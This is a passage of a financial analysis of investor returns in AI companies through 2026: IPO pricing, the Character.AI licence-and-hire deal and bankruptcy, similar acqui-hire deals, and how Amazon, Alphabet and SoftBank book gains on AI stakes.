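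Benchmark, one of the first investors in Cerebras, held a stake worth $3.2 billion at the listing price, 12 times the $268 million it had invested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Benchmark, Eclipse Reap Billions in Returns From Cerebras IPO* (2026). That multiple combines purchases with very different returns. The prospectus shows that Benchmark invested $225 million of the total at $89.02 a share, only months before the listing. At $82.67 a share, that purchase was worth about $209 million, a loss of 7%. The other $43 million had bought about 14.8 million shares, worth some $1.2 billion, or 28 times what Benchmark paid. An investor who joined only in the last round could have had no gain at the listing.

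### Firmus and Nscale

Public investors refused the price Firmus wanted. Firmus, an Nvidia-backed Australian operator of AI data centres that began as a bitcoin miner, planned to raise $5 billion in October 2026. Levi (2026), in *Nvidia-backed AI startup Firmus abruptly cancels $5 billion IPO*, reported that it wanted a valuation of $30.6 billion, nearly three times its previous valuation, and that it cancelled the IPO days after signalling strong demand.

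Firmus blamed volatile markets for the cancelled IPO and said it would raise money privately instead, according to Murdoch and Chen (2026), in *Australian Nvidia-backed AI data centre operator Firmus scraps $5 billion IPO*, who describe demand as lukewarm. In *Hero to zero* (2026), the Australian news agency AAP attributed the cancellation to investors' doubts about the valuation, and The Bull's *Firmus IPO Officially Shelved* (2026) similarly pointed to the gap between private valuations and public markets. The price looks like the better explanation, because Anthropic completed a far larger listing six weeks later in a falling market, after accepting a valuation well below the most optimistic forecasts.

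Nscale, a British company that also builds AI data centres with Nvidia's backing, applied in September to list in New York. It wanted a valuation of about $30 billion, according to 钛媒体's *消息称AI云厂商Nscale IPO估值目标遭投资者反对*. Other reports, including Reuters' *AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports* (2026), put the target at $35 billion. After Firmus failed, some investors suggested $16 billion to $19 billion. Microsoft, a shareholder and customer, had also pulled out of one of Nscale's British projects. By early December Nscale was planning to list in the first quarter of 2027, most likely in March.

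The delay matters more to Nscale than to a company with cash to spare. 东方财富网's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026) reports that Nscale must raise at least $30 billion to build the data centres for a $44.6 billion contract with Anthropic, and that Anthropic may be able to end the contract if the money or the buildings come too late. The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* identified the unbuilt sites as the main weakness in the company's case.

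Neither company is known to have received an offer below its last private valuation. Press reports put Nscale at $14.6 billion in a March 2026 round, so even the lowest suggested valuation would have been a gain for that round's investors. Both companies tried and failed to double or triple their private valuations in a few months, as Cerebras had done in May. The rule also covers OpenAI, which put off its listing while trying to fill a private round at $1.25 trillion.

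### Earlier large technology listings

Falling below the listing price in the first year is common even for companies that later do very well.

| Company | Listed | Listing price | First close | About a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | May 2012 | $38 | $38.23 | about $26 |
| Alibaba | September 2014 | $68 | $93.89 | about $66 |
| Uber | May 2019 | $45 | $41.57 | about $33 |
| Arm | September 2023 | $51 | $63.59 | about $140 |

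Uber listed in 2019 below the $48.77 a share that private investors had paid in 2016. Shares in the design-software company Figma rose sharply on their first day of trading in July 2025, but slid as the end of the lock-up approached. Six months after the listing they were 35% below the listing price.

These companies are a poor sample because they are famous cases. In *The Long-Run Performance of Initial Public Offerings* (1991), the economist Jay Ritter followed a broader sample of 1,526 companies that listed in the US between 1975 and 1984. Someone who bought each at its first closing price and held for three years gained 34% on average, against 62% for listed companies of similar size in the same industries. Young companies, and those that listed in years with many listings, did worst.

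Later work weakened the result. Ritter and Ivo Welch, in *A Review of IPO Activity, Pricing, and Allocations* (2002), found that companies that listed between 1980 and 2001 trailed the market by 23 percentage points over three years, but trailed companies of similar size and valuation by only about 5. Newly listed companies do badly partly because small, expensive companies do. CoreWeave and Anthropic were far larger than the typical company in either study, so neither average is a forecast for them.

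### What four listings can show

Comparing the four companies on one date, 20 November 2026, shows how returns differed between groups of buyers. Each figure is that day's share price divided by the price the buyer paid.

| Company | Bought at the last private price | Bought at the listing price | Bought at the first close |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cerebras | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
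| SpaceX | 1.21 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Anthropic | 1.55 | 1.10 | 0.94 |
| Simple average | 1.17 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The last private investors were ahead on average, while those who bought at the first day's closing price had lost a quarter of their money. These returns depend heavily on the date, because AI shares were then near their lowest point of the autumn. Anthropic's shares were 31% higher two weeks later, and in June every private investor in Cerebras would have had a large gain. The four companies also depend on the same spending on AI, so their results are closer to one observation than to four independent ones.

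The largest bias comes from which companies list. A company and its bankers sound out large investors first, and the company can stop if it dislikes their response. Suppose ten AI companies have the same private valuation, and public investors would pay 50% more than that for five of them and 30% less for the other five. If only the first five list, every listing shows a 50% gain, although the average across all ten would be 10%. The companies that don't list keep their old private price, and funds may go on using it as the starting point for valuing their stakes.

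Exit values look worse when the sample also includes failures and sales to other companies. In Gornall and Strebulaev's study of unicorns, the weakest 40% of exits averaged well below the last private valuation, and most of the companies had not exited.

Selection doesn't always favour the company. CoreWeave accepted a lower price than it wanted because it needed money for chips, and Nscale may have to do the same in 2027. Firmus chose the private market, where a few investors can set a price without the agreement of the institutions that turned down its listing. If they agree on a high price, funds that own Firmus shares can base their valuations on it.

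## Character.AI and the deals that hired away a startup's team

In December 2026 a bidder won the chatbot platform Character.AI at a bankruptcy auction for just over $32 million, about 3% of the $1 billion valuation that venture investors had put on the company in 2023. The auction price is a poor measure of those investors' return, because a deal with Google had bought them out in August 2024 at about 2.5 times the 2023 share price.

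### What investors and staff received in 2024

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 to start Character.AI, whose users chat with invented or imitated characters. In 2023 the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $150 million Series A round at a $1 billion valuation. A year later the company hoped to raise more at a valuation above $5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2024), but the talks stalled for months. TechYes' *Google takes another startup out of the AI race* reports that subscriptions didn't come close to covering the company's costs. Free open-source models were also making it harder to justify training its own.

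On 2 August 2024 the company announced a deal with Google instead. Google took a non-exclusive licence to its models and hired both founders and about 30 researchers, leaving roughly 140 people at Character.AI. The company's leaders told staff that investors would get about $88 a share, according to the news report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Hires Character.AI Cofounders and Licenses Its Models*.

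That price implies that Series A investors paid about $35 a share. Their $150 million would have bought about 4.3 million shares, for which they received about $375 million. If the cash arrived that August, the IRR was around 90% a year. Axios' *Google's deal for Character.AI is about fundraising fatigue* (2024) reported that no investor kept a stake, so the Series A investors' DPI on the holding equalled their TVPI, about 2.5 before fees.

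Earlier investors must have done better, but their multiple isn't public. Character.AI had raised a total of $193 million, according to a Reuters report by Gold, which suggests about $43 million came in outside the Series A. Homebrew, a venture firm that backed the company, published a thank-you note, *Congrats to Character.ai on its Agreement With Google* (2024), but didn't give its return.

Employees received cash for their vested shares at the same price and were due further payments as the rest of their grants vested. Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars from his stake, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by OODA Loop.

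Press reports usually put the whole deal at $2.7 billion, while $88 a share valued the company at $2.5 billion. The other $200 million may have stayed in the business, since the company said the agreement would give it "increased funding", as CRN's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal* reported. The employees then became the owners, an arrangement the interim chief executive called a "very unique structure" in an interview relayed by EM360Tech. As owners, they bore most of any later fall in the company's value.

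### A licence fee and job offers instead of a purchase

A licence-and-hire deal has four steps:

1. The buyer pays the startup a fee for the right to use its technology. The licence is usually non-exclusive, so the startup keeps the technology and can license it to others.
2. The buyer offers jobs to the founders and the staff it wants. Their new pay comes straight from the buyer.
3. The startup passes most of the fee to its shareholders, by buying back their shares or paying a dividend.
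4. The startup carries on with fewer people, keeping its customers, contracts and legal liabilities.

These deals appeal to buyers partly because they are fast. Buying Character.AI outright would probably have meant a long antitrust review, which TechYes gives as the likely reason for the deal's structure. Some antitrust risk remained. Fortune (2025) reported that US enforcers were examining whether partnerships with AI startups gave the largest technology companies an unfair advantage. Leaving the company's liabilities behind also didn't fully protect Google, which joined Character.AI in January 2026 in settling lawsuits over harm to teenagers.

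The third step matters a great deal to shareholders. Startup charters normally require the company to pay liquidation preferences when it is sold. The NVCA's model charter, which many US startups adapt, also treats an exclusive licence of substantially all the company's assets as a sale. A non-exclusive licence may fall outside that definition. If it does, the preferences don't apply automatically, and the board, investors and founders have to negotiate who gets what. The fee is normally taxable income for the startup, so some of it may go to tax before shareholders are paid.

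### What was left to sell in 2026

Within a year of the Google deal, Character.AI's executives were discussing selling the company. The Information reported that they also talked to investors about raising a few hundred million dollars at a valuation above $1 billion. By then the company had about 70 employees, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. Lawsuits and regulators' inquiries deterred investors.

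Character.AI's monthly subscription revenue rose from $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026, and advertising, introduced in mid-2025, added about $2.5 million a month. But the company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and computing made up 45% of its costs. These figures come from the chief executive's sworn declaration, as reported in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026). *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) calls the failure one of the first dominoes to fall in the AI bubble. This is a fair point about the app's economics, though its venture investors did well.

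On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11, the US procedure for reorganising or selling an insolvent company under court supervision, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). By then, Disney had repeated much of what Google did, at a far lower price. Disney hired Character.AI's chief executive as its own chief technology officer, and 66 of the startup's 86 employees accepted jobs there, according to *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (Rijo, 2026). Disney also offered $20 million for a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims.

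A newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, bid for the app itself. It is backed by the New York investment firm Octave Advisors and opened with an offer of $10 million, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). The auction raised that to more than $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration", according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives the cash part as $24.7 million. In early December both sales still needed the court's approval, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December, and 42 state attorneys general had objected to a transfer of users' chats.

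The winning bid is about half the app's annualised revenue. The two sales total $52 million, less than the $59.4 million the company had in the bank when it filed. If losses continued at the August rate until the planned closing at the end of December, the company would have roughly $80 million, including the cash from both sales. Lawyers, advisers and creditors, including anyone with a valid claim from the lawsuits, are paid before the employee shareholders.

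Google evidently paid most of the $2.5 billion for people. Many inside Google saw Shazeer's return as the main reason for the size of the fee, according to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by OODA Loop. He left for OpenAI in 2026, after less than two years (Siegler, 2026, *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*). So if Google overpaid, its shareholders bore the loss.

### Who would have been paid if Google had not come

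Character.AI's figures can also show how a liquidation preference divides a payout. The Series A investors put in $150 million for 15% of the company. Suppose that the earlier investors, who put in $43 million, also held 15%, and that founders and staff held the other 70%. Suppose also that each investor may either take the original investment back or convert to common shares, and that all investors rank equally.

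On these terms, converting pays an investor more only when the total payout exceeds the post-money valuation at which they bought, which was $1 billion for the Series A investors.

| Paid to shareholders | Series A investors | Earlier investors | Founders and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion | $375 million (2.5 times their money) | $375 million (8.7 times) | $1,750 million (70%) |
| $600 million | $150 million (1.0) | $79 million (1.8) | $371 million (62%) |
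| $250 million | $150 million (1.0) | $43 million (1.0) | $57 million (23%) |
| $52 million | $40 million (0.27) | $12 million (0.27) | nothing |

At a sale price of $600 million, a 15% share would be only $90 million, so the Series A investors take their $150 million back. The earlier investors do better by converting, and split the remaining $450 million with founders and staff 15 to 70. At $250 million, both groups of investors take their money back. At $52 million, the total of the two bankruptcy sales, the proceeds don't cover the $193 million invested, so the investors divide them in proportion to what they put in. If the Series A shares had ranked first, their holders would have taken all $52 million and the earlier investors nothing.

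The last row ignores creditors, so it shows the most that shareholders could have received if the bankruptcy had been their only exit. Without the Google deal, the Series A investors' DPI would have been at most 0.27, or 0.35 with seniority, instead of about 2.5.

Founders and staff bear most of the cost of a preference, and a licence-and-hire deal can shift that cost onto the staff the buyer doesn't hire. In the $250 million case, a buyer could pay a licence fee of $193 million, just enough to repay the investors, and spend the other $57 million on pay for the people it hires. The investors get what a sale would have given them and the buyer spends the same amount, but an employee who holds common shares and gets no job offer receives nothing.

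### Inflection, Scale AI, Windsurf and Groq

Large technology companies made several similar deals in 2024 and 2025. The terms are private, so the figures below come from press reports or calculations based on them.

| Company | Buyer and date | Last valuation | Reported payment | Cash multiple, latest investors | Cash multiple, earlier investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft, March 2024 | $4 billion | $650 million | 1.1 | 1.5 |
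| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | $1 billion | $2.7 billion | 2.5 | not reported |
| Scale AI | Meta, June 2025 | $13.8 billion | $14.3 billion for 49% | about 1.0, plus shares | about 1.8 for the 2021 round, plus shares |
| Windsurf | Google, July 2025 | $1.25 billion | $2.4 billion | perhaps 1.4 | about 3 and nearly 8 |
| Groq | Nvidia, December 2025 | $6.9 billion | $20 billion | 2.9 | about 6.4 for the 2024 round |

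Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi, is the case where the reported returns are hardest to reconcile with the fee. Its investors had put in about $225 million in a first round and $1.3 billion in June 2023. Repaying them 1.5 and 1.1 times would take almost $1.8 billion, nearly three times Microsoft's $650 million fee. Under ordinary preferences, the fee would have returned 43 cents on the dollar and left common shareholders with nothing. Unspent cash could explain part of the difference, because the large round had closed only nine months earlier. Microsoft and Nvidia were also investors and may have settled on other terms. The reported multiples therefore don't establish that every investor was paid that much in cash.

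Meta bought non-voting shares in Scale AI, which supplies labelled training data, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. The deal included no licence. Scale paid out the money to its shareholders, including staff with vested shares, and they all kept their shares. Assuming Scale paid out all $14.3 billion, an investor from the 2024 round at $13.8 billion got back about 1.04 times the investment in cash. The deal valued Scale at $29 billion, so the retained shares were worth roughly the same amount on paper. That paper value is much less certain, because Google, one of Scale's largest customers, reportedly planned to leave once Meta owned half of the company, and Scale cut 14% of its staff a month later.

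Google paid $2.4 billion in its deal with Windsurf, an AI coding startup, after OpenAI's agreement to buy the company for about $3 billion collapsed. Investors reportedly received half. The other half went into pay packages for about 40 people whom Google hired, much of it for the two founders. Greenoaks, the largest early backer, turned $65 million into about $500 million. Kleiner Perkins, which led the Series B round at a $500 million valuation, made about three times its money. Windsurf's share price had roughly doubled between that round and the last one, so investors in the last round probably made about 1.4 times their money, even though Google paid almost twice the company's last valuation.

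Most of Windsurf's roughly 250 employees got no offer from Google, and many who had joined recently got nothing from Google's payment. Windsurf kept more than $100 million in cash. A few days later, Cognition, another AI coding company, bought what remained of Windsurf and agreed to give every employee a share of the proceeds.

Staff at Groq, a chip designer, fared better. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence and hired the founder, Jonathan Ross, along with most of the workforce. Shareholders were due payments based on a $20 billion valuation, with about 85% upfront, 10% in mid-2026 and the rest at the end of 2026. Employees who moved received cash for vested shares and Nvidia stock for unvested ones. If Nvidia has kept to that schedule, an investor in Groq's September 2025 round has so far received about 2.75 times their investment in cash, most of it within months.

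All five groups of late investors apparently got at least their money back, but the sample includes only startups whose staff a very rich company wanted to hire. When no company wants a startup's staff, its investors have to rely on what its assets sell for.

### Builder.ai, where creditors came first

The London company Builder.ai promised customers that its AI would make building an app as easy as ordering a pizza. It raised more than $450 million from investors including Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, and was worth up to $1.5 billion in 2023, according to press reports.

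Builder.ai collapsed in May 2025. The company had found that its 2024 revenue was about $55 million, far below the $220 million it had earlier told investors. Viola Credit, which had led a $50 million loan to Builder.ai, then seized $37 million from the company's accounts, leaving about $5 million. Builder.ai could not pay its staff and entered insolvency proceedings.

It also owed about $85 million to Amazon and $30 million to Microsoft for cloud computing. Even before the lender acted, the company had about $42 million in cash and owed these three creditors at least $165 million. Its other assets were software and customer contracts that had never covered its costs.

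The liquidation preference didn't help the preferred shareholders, because it ranked them ahead of other shareholders but behind every creditor. They had invested more than ten times the cash that was left, yet they ended up in the same position as employees with common shares. A fund that had held its shares since the first round would have a DPI of zero on the investment, whatever valuation it had reported in 2023.

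## AI stakes in the accounts of Amazon, Alphabet and SoftBank

Venture funds report their valuations only to their limited partners, but a listed company that owns part of a startup has to publish large gains and losses on it every quarter. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported net income of $62.6 billion, more than three times the figure a year earlier. About 62% of its pre-tax profit was a non-cash gain from raising the value of its Anthropic shares after Anthropic's May funding round.

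### How another investor's purchase becomes profit

US accounting rules let a company with a small, passive stake in a private business keep the stake on its books at cost until there is evidence of a different value, usually a new sale of shares. When the business sells identical or similar shares in an orderly transaction, the company has to revalue its stake accordingly and include the change in that quarter's profit.

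Suppose a retailer paid $1 billion for 100 million shares in a startup, or $10 each, and two years later other investors buy new shares at $50. The retailer reports a $4 billion profit, though it has sold nothing. If the startup's business then weakens and nobody trades the shares, the retailer can keep them at $50 until the loss of value is serious enough to require a write-down. A venture fund, by contrast, is supposed to re-estimate the value at every reporting date.

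The equity method applies when an investor has significant influence over a company, typically with a stake of 20% to 50%. The investor records its share of the company's profits and losses, regardless of what others pay for the shares. Microsoft accounts for its OpenAI stake this way. In the quarter to September 2025, OpenAI's losses reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion, to $27.7 billion, although OpenAI's private valuation was rising. The method can also produce paper gains. In the following quarter, OpenAI's restructuring added $7.6 billion to Microsoft's net income.

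| Accounting treatment | Example | What changes the recorded value | Where the change appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, adjusted for observed sales | Amazon's preferred shares in Anthropic | A sale of similar shares, or a write-down | Profit |
| Debt available for sale | Amazon's convertible notes from Anthropic | A new estimate every quarter | Shareholders' equity, and profit only on conversion or sale |
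| Equity method | Microsoft's stake in OpenAI | OpenAI's own profit or loss | Profit |
| Fair value through profit | SoftBank's stake in OpenAI | A new estimate every quarter | Profit |

### Amazon's gains followed Anthropic's funding rounds

Amazon booked a gain in each quarter in which Anthropic closed a large round, and almost nothing in the quarters between.

| Quarter | Anthropic's valuation in the round | Amazon's gain, before tax | Share of Amazon's pre-tax profit | Amazon's net income |
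|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $61.5 billion | about $3.3 billion | 15% | $17.1 billion |
| Q3 2025 | $183 billion | $9.5 billion | 34% | $21.2 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $380 billion | $16.8 billion | 42% | $30.3 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $965 billion | $50.5 billion | 62% | $62.6 billion |
| Q3 2026 | no round | none reported | – | $20.7 billion |

The $50.5 billion comes from Amazon's quarterly filing, as quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), and covers only the preferred shares. The earnings release gives $53.4 billion for all non-operating income, most of it from Anthropic. Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026), analysts at S&P Global, warned readers to take this income into account when judging Amazon's unusually large earnings beat. Without the $53.4 billion, and at the same tax rate, net income would have been about $21 billion, up 17% from a year earlier instead of 245%.

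Under the same rule, Amazon reported no new gain on its Anthropic stake in the third quarter of 2026, although by early September resale buyers were offering 35% to 45% more than the May round price for Anthropic shares. Amazon (2026) reported its highest operating margin ever that quarter, but net income fell slightly from a year earlier, mainly because the 2025 quarter had included the $9.5 billion Anthropic gain.

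Amazon's cash-flow statement for the second quarter starts with net income of $62.6 billion and subtracts $53.4 billion of non-operating income, because it was not cash from operations. It then adds back $17.7 billion of deferred tax, most of which is presumably tax on the Anthropic gain that Amazon will owe only when it sells its stake. After these and other adjustments, operating cash flow was $45.4 billion.

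Amazon bought $10 billion of Anthropic's preferred shares that quarter, bringing its total investment to $18 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). The cash Amazon receives from Anthropic comes from selling it computing power. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036.

### A second gain outside net income

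Amazon's paper gain on Anthropic in the second quarter was probably about twice the amount included in its profit. The company recorded another $55.7 billion pre-tax increase in the value of debt securities directly in shareholders' equity. It didn't name the securities in its release, but it had invested $8 billion in Anthropic's convertible notes by the end of 2025, and none of its other debt securities is likely to have risen so much.

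When such notes convert into shares, the accumulated gain moves into profit. This seems to have happened on a smaller scale in the first quarter, when Amazon moved $4.5 billion of earlier gains on debt securities into profit. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the finance newsletter capefearadvisors, quotes a $12.3 billion increase for the same quarter, which Amazon attributed mainly to its preferred shares in Anthropic. The two amounts add up to the $16.8 billion that Amazon reported.

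These gains also make Amazon's debt look smaller relative to its equity. Its long-term debt almost doubled in the first half of 2026, from $65.6 billion to $128.9 billion, as it paid for data centres. Shareholders' equity rose from $411.1 billion to $551.6 billion, so debt went from 16% of equity to 23%. Roughly $90 billion of that increase in equity was after-tax unrealised gains, and without them the ratio would be about 28%. Amazon can easily carry that much debt, but it has to service it with cash.

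### Alphabet

Alphabet, Google's parent, follows the same rules but said less about the source of its gains in 2025. In the first quarter it reported an $8.0 billion unrealised gain on a stake in a private company it didn't name, which the press identified as Anthropic. The gain was 19% of Alphabet's pre-tax profit. In the third quarter, its net gains on all equity securities were $10.7 billion, or 24% of pre-tax profit. Anthropic's September funding round probably accounts for most of those gains, but the figure includes other holdings too.

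Both gains were unrealised, so neither brought in cash. Amazon owned nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14% when the company listed, according to *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026). The May round therefore raised the value of the two stakes by similar amounts. How much of Google's increase reached Alphabet's profit depends on how its stake was split between shares and notes.

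### SoftBank's profits, losses and loans

SoftBank reports under international accounting standards. It estimates the value of its OpenAI stake every quarter and includes the change in its profit. It has also counted gains on shares it had agreed to buy but not yet paid for, because an agreement to buy at a fixed price gains value when the share price rises. In the half-year to September 2025, SoftBank's gain on OpenAI was about ¥2.2 trillion, roughly three-quarters of its ¥2.9 trillion net profit, although the gain is before tax and the net profit is after tax.

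After a profit a year earlier, SoftBank lost ¥1.12 trillion ($7.1 billion) in July to September 2026, when analysts had expected a ¥129 billion profit, according to 观点新媒体's *软银第二财季亏损1.12万亿日元 对OpenAI累计投资646亿美元* (2026). *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter* (Kageyama, 2026) linked the loss to worries about AI investments.

日本時事新聞's *ソフトバンクG、4〜9月期は純損失7680億円 米国の発電設備の見直しで5972億円の損失* (2026) reported that SoftBank lost ¥597 billion on power-generation equipment in the United States in the half-year. If all of that fell in the second quarter, it accounts for just over half of SoftBank's loss that quarter. OpenAI's valuation doesn't explain the loss, because OpenAI bought back employees' shares in August at the March valuation, and by mid-September investors were offering a higher one.

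SoftBank had paid $54.6 billion for its OpenAI shares by the end of September and paid another $10 billion the next day. Its stake of about 13% is worth about $111 billion at the March valuation of $852 billion, a paper gain of about $46 billion. At the autumn price, the gain is about $95 billion. OpenAI hasn't listed or paid dividends, so SoftBank has had no cash return from the company.

A shareholder who can't or won't sell can still borrow against the shares. In a margin loan, the lender takes shares as security and demands more security or repayment if their price falls too far. For example, if a company borrows $10 billion against shares worth $30 billion, and the loan may not exceed half the shares' value, it reaches that limit when the shares fall by a third, to $20 billion. If they fall further, the borrower must find cash or more shares, probably while markets are falling.

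Lenders prefer shares that have a daily market price and can be sold quickly. SoftBank has long borrowed against its stake in the listed chip designer Arm, and in 2025 it raised that loan facility to $20 billion. OpenAI's shares are much worse security, because nobody knows what price a large block would sell for and OpenAI has to approve any transfer. SoftBank's $40 billion bridge loan for OpenAI was unsecured, so the lenders rely on SoftBank as a whole, including its other assets, for repayment.

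SoftBank's policy is to keep net debt below 25% of the value of its holdings in normal times. Suppose it owned $240 billion of shares and owed $48 billion, a ratio of 20%. If the shares fell 30%, they would be worth $168 billion and the ratio would rise to almost 29%. To get back to 25%, SoftBank would have to sell $8 billion of shares and repay debt with the money. Most of that would have to come from listed holdings, because OpenAI's shares are hard to sell. In October 2025 SoftBank sold its whole Nvidia stake for $5.8 billion while it was raising cash for OpenAI, though it was not under pressure from a rising ratio.

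Such a loan is therefore not a return on the investment. At an assumed 8% interest rate, borrowing $30 billion would cost SoftBank $2.4 billion a year until OpenAI goes public or SoftBank finds the money elsewhere.

### Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and a net loss of $80.7 billion. EconoTimes reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, $72.4 billion of the loss, or 90%, came from changes in the fair value of convertible notes, derivative liabilities and SAFEs (agreements that give investors shares later). The remaining $8.3 billion is the part to compare with revenue, and equals about half of it. Mowshowitz's figure of about $80 billion for the notes is close to the whole half-year loss, so he may have rounded up or covered a longer period.

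The non-cash charge on the notes grows with the share price. Suppose a startup borrows $1 billion on a note that converts at $10 a share, so it owes the lender 100 million shares. When investors pay $50 a share, those shares are worth $5 billion, and the startup records a $4 billion loss. The liability disappears when the note converts.

The loss is still real. Anthropic owed investors shares worth far more than the money it had received for them, and its other shareholders bear that cost through dilution. But the loss comes from having raised money cheaply in the past, and it doesn't show whether the business makes money.

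Capefearadvisors says the investor's gain is the issuer's charge, and uses Amazon's preferred shares as the example. This is right for the notes but probably not for the preferred shares. A company doesn't normally revalue preferred shares that it classes as equity, so Amazon's $50.5 billion gain on them would have no counterpart in Anthropic's loss. Amazon's gain on debt securities, which was $56.8 billion before tax for the half-year, is a better match. If all of it came from Anthropic's notes, the notes Amazon holds account for almost four-fifths of Anthropic's charge. Amazon has kept most of this gain out of its profit.

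OpenAI's accounts have a similar gap. The newsletter capefearadvisors analyses an income statement in which about $40 billion of charges separate the operating loss from the net loss. It attributes these charges to revaluing convertible and preferred securities.

### What a daily price changes

Now that Anthropic trades on Nasdaq, Amazon and Alphabet no longer need to wait for a funding round to revalue their stakes. They should value their shares at the market price on the last day of each quarter and record the change in profit. The new US rule allowing a discount for sale restrictions covers only investment funds, so neither company can mark down its stake because of a lock-up.

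The size of the swings depends on how many Anthropic shares each company owns. Amazon's stake of nearly 15% is about 2.6 billion shares if measured against the fully diluted count of 17.8 billion. That count fits better than the count of outstanding shares, which would give Amazon fewer than 2 billion. Amazon's $18 billion investment and the gains it had recorded by June, including those on the notes, come to about $180 billion, or roughly 3 billion shares at May's price, so 2.6 billion may be somewhat too low. The fully diluted count also explains the combined figure for the two stakes in *Amazon and Google Are Sitting on a $411 Billion Anthropic Windfall* (Ehsan, 2026), which is about 29% of the $1.4 trillion valuation that Anthropic was then seeking.

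At that share count, each $1 change in Anthropic's share price moves Amazon's pre-tax profit by about $2.6 billion. The price rose from $81.91 on 24 November to $119.68 in early December, which added about $98 billion to the value of Amazon's stake, or three and a half times the company's operating income for the third quarter.

Amazon could therefore report unusually large gains for the fourth quarter. If the shares end December at $100, the rise since May's $58.90 would be worth about $107 billion. If the notes converted at the listing, as such notes usually do, the gains Amazon has kept in shareholders' equity would also move into profit. Those gains were roughly $66 billion after tax at the end of June, or nearly $90 billion before tax. Amazon may also have to revalue the $15 billion of OpenAI shares it bought in March, because OpenAI's autumn round priced similar shares about 47% higher.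 That would add another $7 billion.

Amazon had a similar experience earlier with its stake in Rivian, an electric-vehicle maker. It booked a pre-tax gain of $11.8 billion in the quarter when Rivian listed, in late 2021. Rivian's shares then fell, and a $12.7 billion loss on the stake in 2022 left Amazon with a net loss for the year even though its operations were profitable.

SoftBank still has to estimate OpenAI's value, and Anthropic is now the most obvious listed company to compare it with. A sharp fall in Anthropic's shares could therefore force SoftBank to lower the value it reports for its OpenAI stake, even if OpenAI sold no shares that quarter. Anthropic's revaluation charges should stop once the notes have converted, and its reported losses will then be a much better guide to its business.

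## Venture funds since 2021, on paper and in cash

A typical venture fund that started in 2017 reports a total value nearly twice what its limited partners paid in, but it has returned only about a third of their money. Funds that started in 2021, when startup prices were at a peak, are barely above break-even on paper, and most had paid out nothing at the last count. Venture capital as a whole still had a good 2025 because a few companies rose enormously in value, but most of that gain is in shares the funds haven't sold.

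### Results by starting year

Limited partners compare a fund with others that started in the same year, because those funds bought at similar prices and have had the same time to sell. Cambridge Associates, which advises endowments and pension funds, keeps records that allow this comparison, but since 2021 it has sold many of the reports it used to give away, according to its *Index and Selected Benchmark Statistics* (2026). The fullest free figures come from Carta and from AngelList, which administers early-stage funds. Their clients are mostly small funds, and 89% of the 2,775 funds in Carta's *VC Fund Performance* (2026) have less than $100 million.

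| Starting year | Median TVPI | TVPI needed to be in the top quarter | Median DPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.89 | 2.53 | 0.28 to 0.34 |
| 2018 | – | – | 0 |
| 2019 | 1.33 | 1.90 | 0 to 0.15 |
| 2020 | – | – | about 0 |
| 2021 | 1.12 | – | 0 |
| 2022 and 2023 | just above 1 | – | 0 |

The TVPI figures for 2017 and 2019 come from Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance* (2026). Those from 2021 onwards come from Othman's *Fund Benchmarks* (2026), which covers AngelList's funds up to 1 July 2026. The zeros are from September 2025. SaaStr's *The Real Truth About VC Fund Returns in 2025*, a blog post on Carta's data, reports that more than half of the funds started in each year from 2018 to 2024 had paid out nothing by then.

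Small differences in these numbers mean little. Carta put the median TVPI of 2017 funds at 1.95 in mid-2025, 1.76 a quarter later and 1.89 at the end of the year, yet its 2026 report describes a steady climb over the same period. The set of funds presumably changes as clients join and leave. Carta's figure for the share of 2019 funds that have paid out anything also fell, from 53% in the mid-2025 edition of *VC Fund Performance* to less than half in the 2026 edition. Either way, the typical 2019 fund has returned almost nothing after about seven years.

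AngelList and Carta differ much more on paper values than on cash. AngelList's median 2017 fund reached a TVPI of nearly 4 in early 2022 and has since fallen by roughly a quarter, to about 3, compared with 1.89 at Carta. The median DPI is 0.34 at AngelList and 0.28 at Carta.

If the median TVPI and the median DPI for Carta's 2017 funds came from the same fund, 85% of that fund's value would still be unsold. No such assumption is needed for AngelList, because *The Fund Benchmarks Report 2025* (2026) pools all of its funds. On average, a dollar invested in them was worth $2.08 at the end of 2025, of which 19 cents had been paid out in cash. Many of those funds are young, but as a group they have not yet returned the money investors put in.

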